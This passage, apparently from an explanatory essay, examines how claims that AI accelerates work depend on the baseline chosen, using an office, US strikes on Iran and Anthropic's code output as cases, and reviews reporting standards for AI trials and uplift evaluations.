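| Similar office without AI, 2026 | 180 | 1.1 | Did AI raise output? |
| Growth of 2018–24 continued to 2026 | 143 | 1.4 | Is output above its old trend? |
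| Average for 2024 | 99 | 2 | How much has output risen since just before AI? |
| Average for 2018, the first year on record | 33 | 6 | How much has output risen since records began? |

The office's publicist reports an uplift of 6 and a sceptic reports 0.9. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures what AI contributed. The similar office in the other city is the best baseline for measuring AI's contribution if the two offices were alike before 2025, because a new law also simplified applications in both cities that year.

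A fair report would read: "The office decides 1.1 times as many applications as a similar office without AI. Other baselines give 0.9 to 6, and the higher figures include the effects of earlier growth and a change in the law." The average of all five speedups, 2.3, isn't the answer to any of the questions and would change if someone added a sixth baseline.

Even careful analysts disagree more about the size of an effect than about its direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites a large project in which researchers reanalysed published data from the social and behavioural sciences. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its estimate.

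### What existing standards require

Medicine has the most established reporting rules. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Authors have to describe what the comparison group received in enough detail for others to replicate it. An extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI, mostly about the AI itself, such as its version, the skills its users need and the errors it makes. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before the trial.

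*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts such rules to trials of how AI affects human performance. Researchers must justify their choice to give the control group no tool, a different tool or standard practice. They should preregister the trial, choose one main outcome in advance and score both groups' work by the same criteria, preferably with graders who don't know who used AI. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

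For dangerous capabilities, the main concern is what a person could already do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices attempt steps of a simulated attack with and without a model, and calls for "appropriate controls and baselines". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control group participants with internet access may encounter AI in search results or use it after hours.

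Failure to follow the rules may be a bigger problem than a lack of them. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance.

The standards for trials don't cover historical baselines. A control group works through the same months as the group with AI, so researchers never have to choose between 1991 and 2003 as the baseline. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* is more relevant because it covers comparisons without random assignment. It tells officials to establish a baseline early and document exactly how the work is done before AI arrives. That is good advice for a planned roll-out, but nobody can go back and collect better data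 on a war or a drug programme from 20 years ago. Public claims of acceleration often rest on comparisons with past cases like these, for which there is the least guidance.

### A military claim, rewritten

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported the first day's 1,000 targets, Admiral Cooper's "double the scale" comparison with 2003, and then AI's "critical role" in the campaign. All three statements may be true, but a reader could easily conclude that AI doubled the pace. The version below follows the nine items as far as the public record allows.

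> In the first 24 hours of the campaign that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran. In 24 hours on 21–22 March 2003, US and allied forces attacked about 1,000 aim points, or several hundred targets, in Iraq. This was the heaviest bombing of that invasion's first days, so it is a fairer match than the first night. The 2026 count is about the same as the 2003 count of aim points and 2 to 3.3 times the 2003 count of targets. Using published counts from other campaigns as the baseline gives ratios from 0.6 to about 60. In 2026, staff used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. In 2003, they used earlier targeting software, maps and databases. By 2026, the US had also assembled its largest force in the region in a generation and had kept a target list for years. This account is missing what counted as one target in 2026, the share of targets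 Maven proposed, the length of the target list on the first day, the share of strikes that hit the wrong target in either war, any baseline or definition of "no effect" set in advance, and how many fewer targets US forces would have struck without AI.

The number of wrong targets matters, and a count of targets struck doesn't show it. For example, Klare reports that bombing on 28 February killed more than 170 people, mostly students, at a primary school in Minab. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the US responsible.

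With the gaps marked, the claim supports a comparison of two days of bombing but no speedup from AI.

### A claim about code, rewritten

Anthropic wrote that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company published more detail than the Pentagon did, so the rewritten claim has fewer gaps.

> From April to June 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–24, when output was flat. The figure was 3.2 times that of October–December 2025 and 1.4 times that of January–March 2026. A contributor is anyone who wrote merged code in the previous 12 months. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of newly merged code. In 2021–24, engineers wrote nearly all of it themselves, with some help from chatbots in the later years. Many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by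 people, though not all agree. Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. This account omits the number of contributors in each period, the median output, a blind comparison with code from 2024, and how much of the new code is for such extra work. It also omits changes in the mix of staff and projects, the change in finished work, and any baseline or definition of "no effect" set in advance.

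The number of contributors matters because it is the denominator of output per person. Suppose 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day and 100 occasional contributors each merge 10, for an average of 55. If the occasional contributors stop, they drop out of the count within a year and the average rises to 100, about 1.8 times as high, though nobody is merging more. Kwa (2026) thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely at Anthropic, and publishing the number of contributors would show whether that is right.

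Anthropic was more careful with another large figure in the same article. In a test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure the speedup of real training, and explains that they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. Epoch AI also qualified its estimate of how long engineers would have needed to write a body of code without AI. It called the implied time saving an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

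### What these standards cost

Some of the missing facts would help an enemy. Publishing the length of a target list during a war, for example, would show how long a military could keep up its attacks. The military could show the figure to legislators or independent reviewers during the fighting and publish it afterward. Paskov and colleagues suggest a similar system for sensitive trials, in which some readers get more detail than others.

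Companies also keep data private for commercial reasons. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with their interviewees, who expected that three of the trials would never be published because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee said it was often hard to tell from an AI developer's published summary whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

A stricter threshold for evidence also requires more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. If AI had no effect, a result that extreme would occur in fewer than one in 200 trials, compared with one in 20 at the usual threshold. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial then needs 1.7 times as many participants. The guidelines recommend planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations,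 which takes about 330 to 590 people. The median trial in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110, so at the stricter threshold it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting an effect in the middle of that range. A finding of "no significant difference" from a trial that small is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

Good trials are also slow, so people may be using a much stronger model by the time the results appear. METR (2026) concludes from the novice biology trial that rigorous long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. The AI can even change during a trial. One team told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse far more requests, apparently after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version.

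Insisting on AI's exact share of a speedup can also distract from a dangerous overall pace. Kwa imagines a company where AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast while computing power grows eightfold in two years. By the rule of thumb he uses, the faster researchers double the pace of research, and the extra computing power multiplies it by 8^0.45, or about 2.55. If the company's safety threshold were a doubling caused by AI, research would already be 5.1 times as fast when the company reached it. The doubling correctly measures AI's contribution, but the 5.1 is more relevant to whether safety work can keep up.

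### How much proof a decision needs

The evidence needed for a decision depends on how harmful it would be to be wrong in each direction. A measure that costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the acceleration is real is worth taking when the probability of real acceleration is above C ÷ L.

Suppose faster security updates would cost a company $1 million and prevent $20 million of damage if attackers have sped up. The updates are worth the money if the probability that attackers have sped up is above 5%. Now suppose a company could spend $2 million on software that would save it $3 million if the seller's claimed speedup is real. It should buy the software only if the probability that the speedup is real is above 67%.

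Who makes the claim also matters. A seller gains from a high figure, usually has the data and can often run a trial, so a buyer can reasonably assume that a missing fact is unfavourable. People who issue warnings often lack access to the data, and it may be too late to act by the time they get it. The organisation with the data may even gain from a low figure, for example if a high one would trigger its own safety rules. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial of how much AI helps attackers, recommends that regulators require AI developers to report the uplift their models could provide.

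A warning can justify action on weaker evidence, but the estimate should be the same whoever needs it. Someone who thinks AI sped up an activity by a factor of between 1.1 and 2 shouldn't report a factor of 6 just because the danger is serious. An inflated warning makes later warnings less credible, and it also serves as advertising if it comes from the company that sells the AI.

A rough claim is good enough when every reasonable baseline leads to the same decision. Britain's cyber security agency warned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks without giving counts, but the good security practice it recommended is worthwhile whether attacks have doubled or risen tenfold. A safety threshold of 2 is much harder to apply when estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. A company in that position could take easy, reversible precautions once the top of the range passes the threshold, and more burdensome ones once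 the central estimate does.

### What to record now

Some of the missing facts will soon be impossible to collect, because fewer people work without AI each year. Organisations that still have such people, or records of their work, should keep:

- times for a sample of tasks done without AI, with the date, the worker's experience and the tools available
- tasks that people skipped because they would have taken too long
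- samples of finished work from before AI, for blind comparison later
- how staff divided their time before AI, which is the main unknown in Kwa's estimate for Anthropic
- the date each team got access to AI, and the model versions it used
- monthly figures for staff, budgets and computing power, and the dates of rule changes

A baseline measured once can stay useful for a long time. METR values the novice biology trial partly because it showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial finds that AI raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, knowing the baseline will make it easier to judge what that means for biosecurity.

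Companies often release new AI tools in stages because they can't give them to everyone at once, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. This is another chance to collect data, since drawing the order by lot would create a comparison group with little extra effort. If everyone already has access, the UK government guidance suggests randomly choosing who gets training or encouragement to use the tool. Suppose training raises the share of staff who use AI from 40% to 60%, and average output by 3%. The gain among the additional users is then 3% ÷ 0.2, or 15%, as long as the training raised output only by getting more people to use AI.
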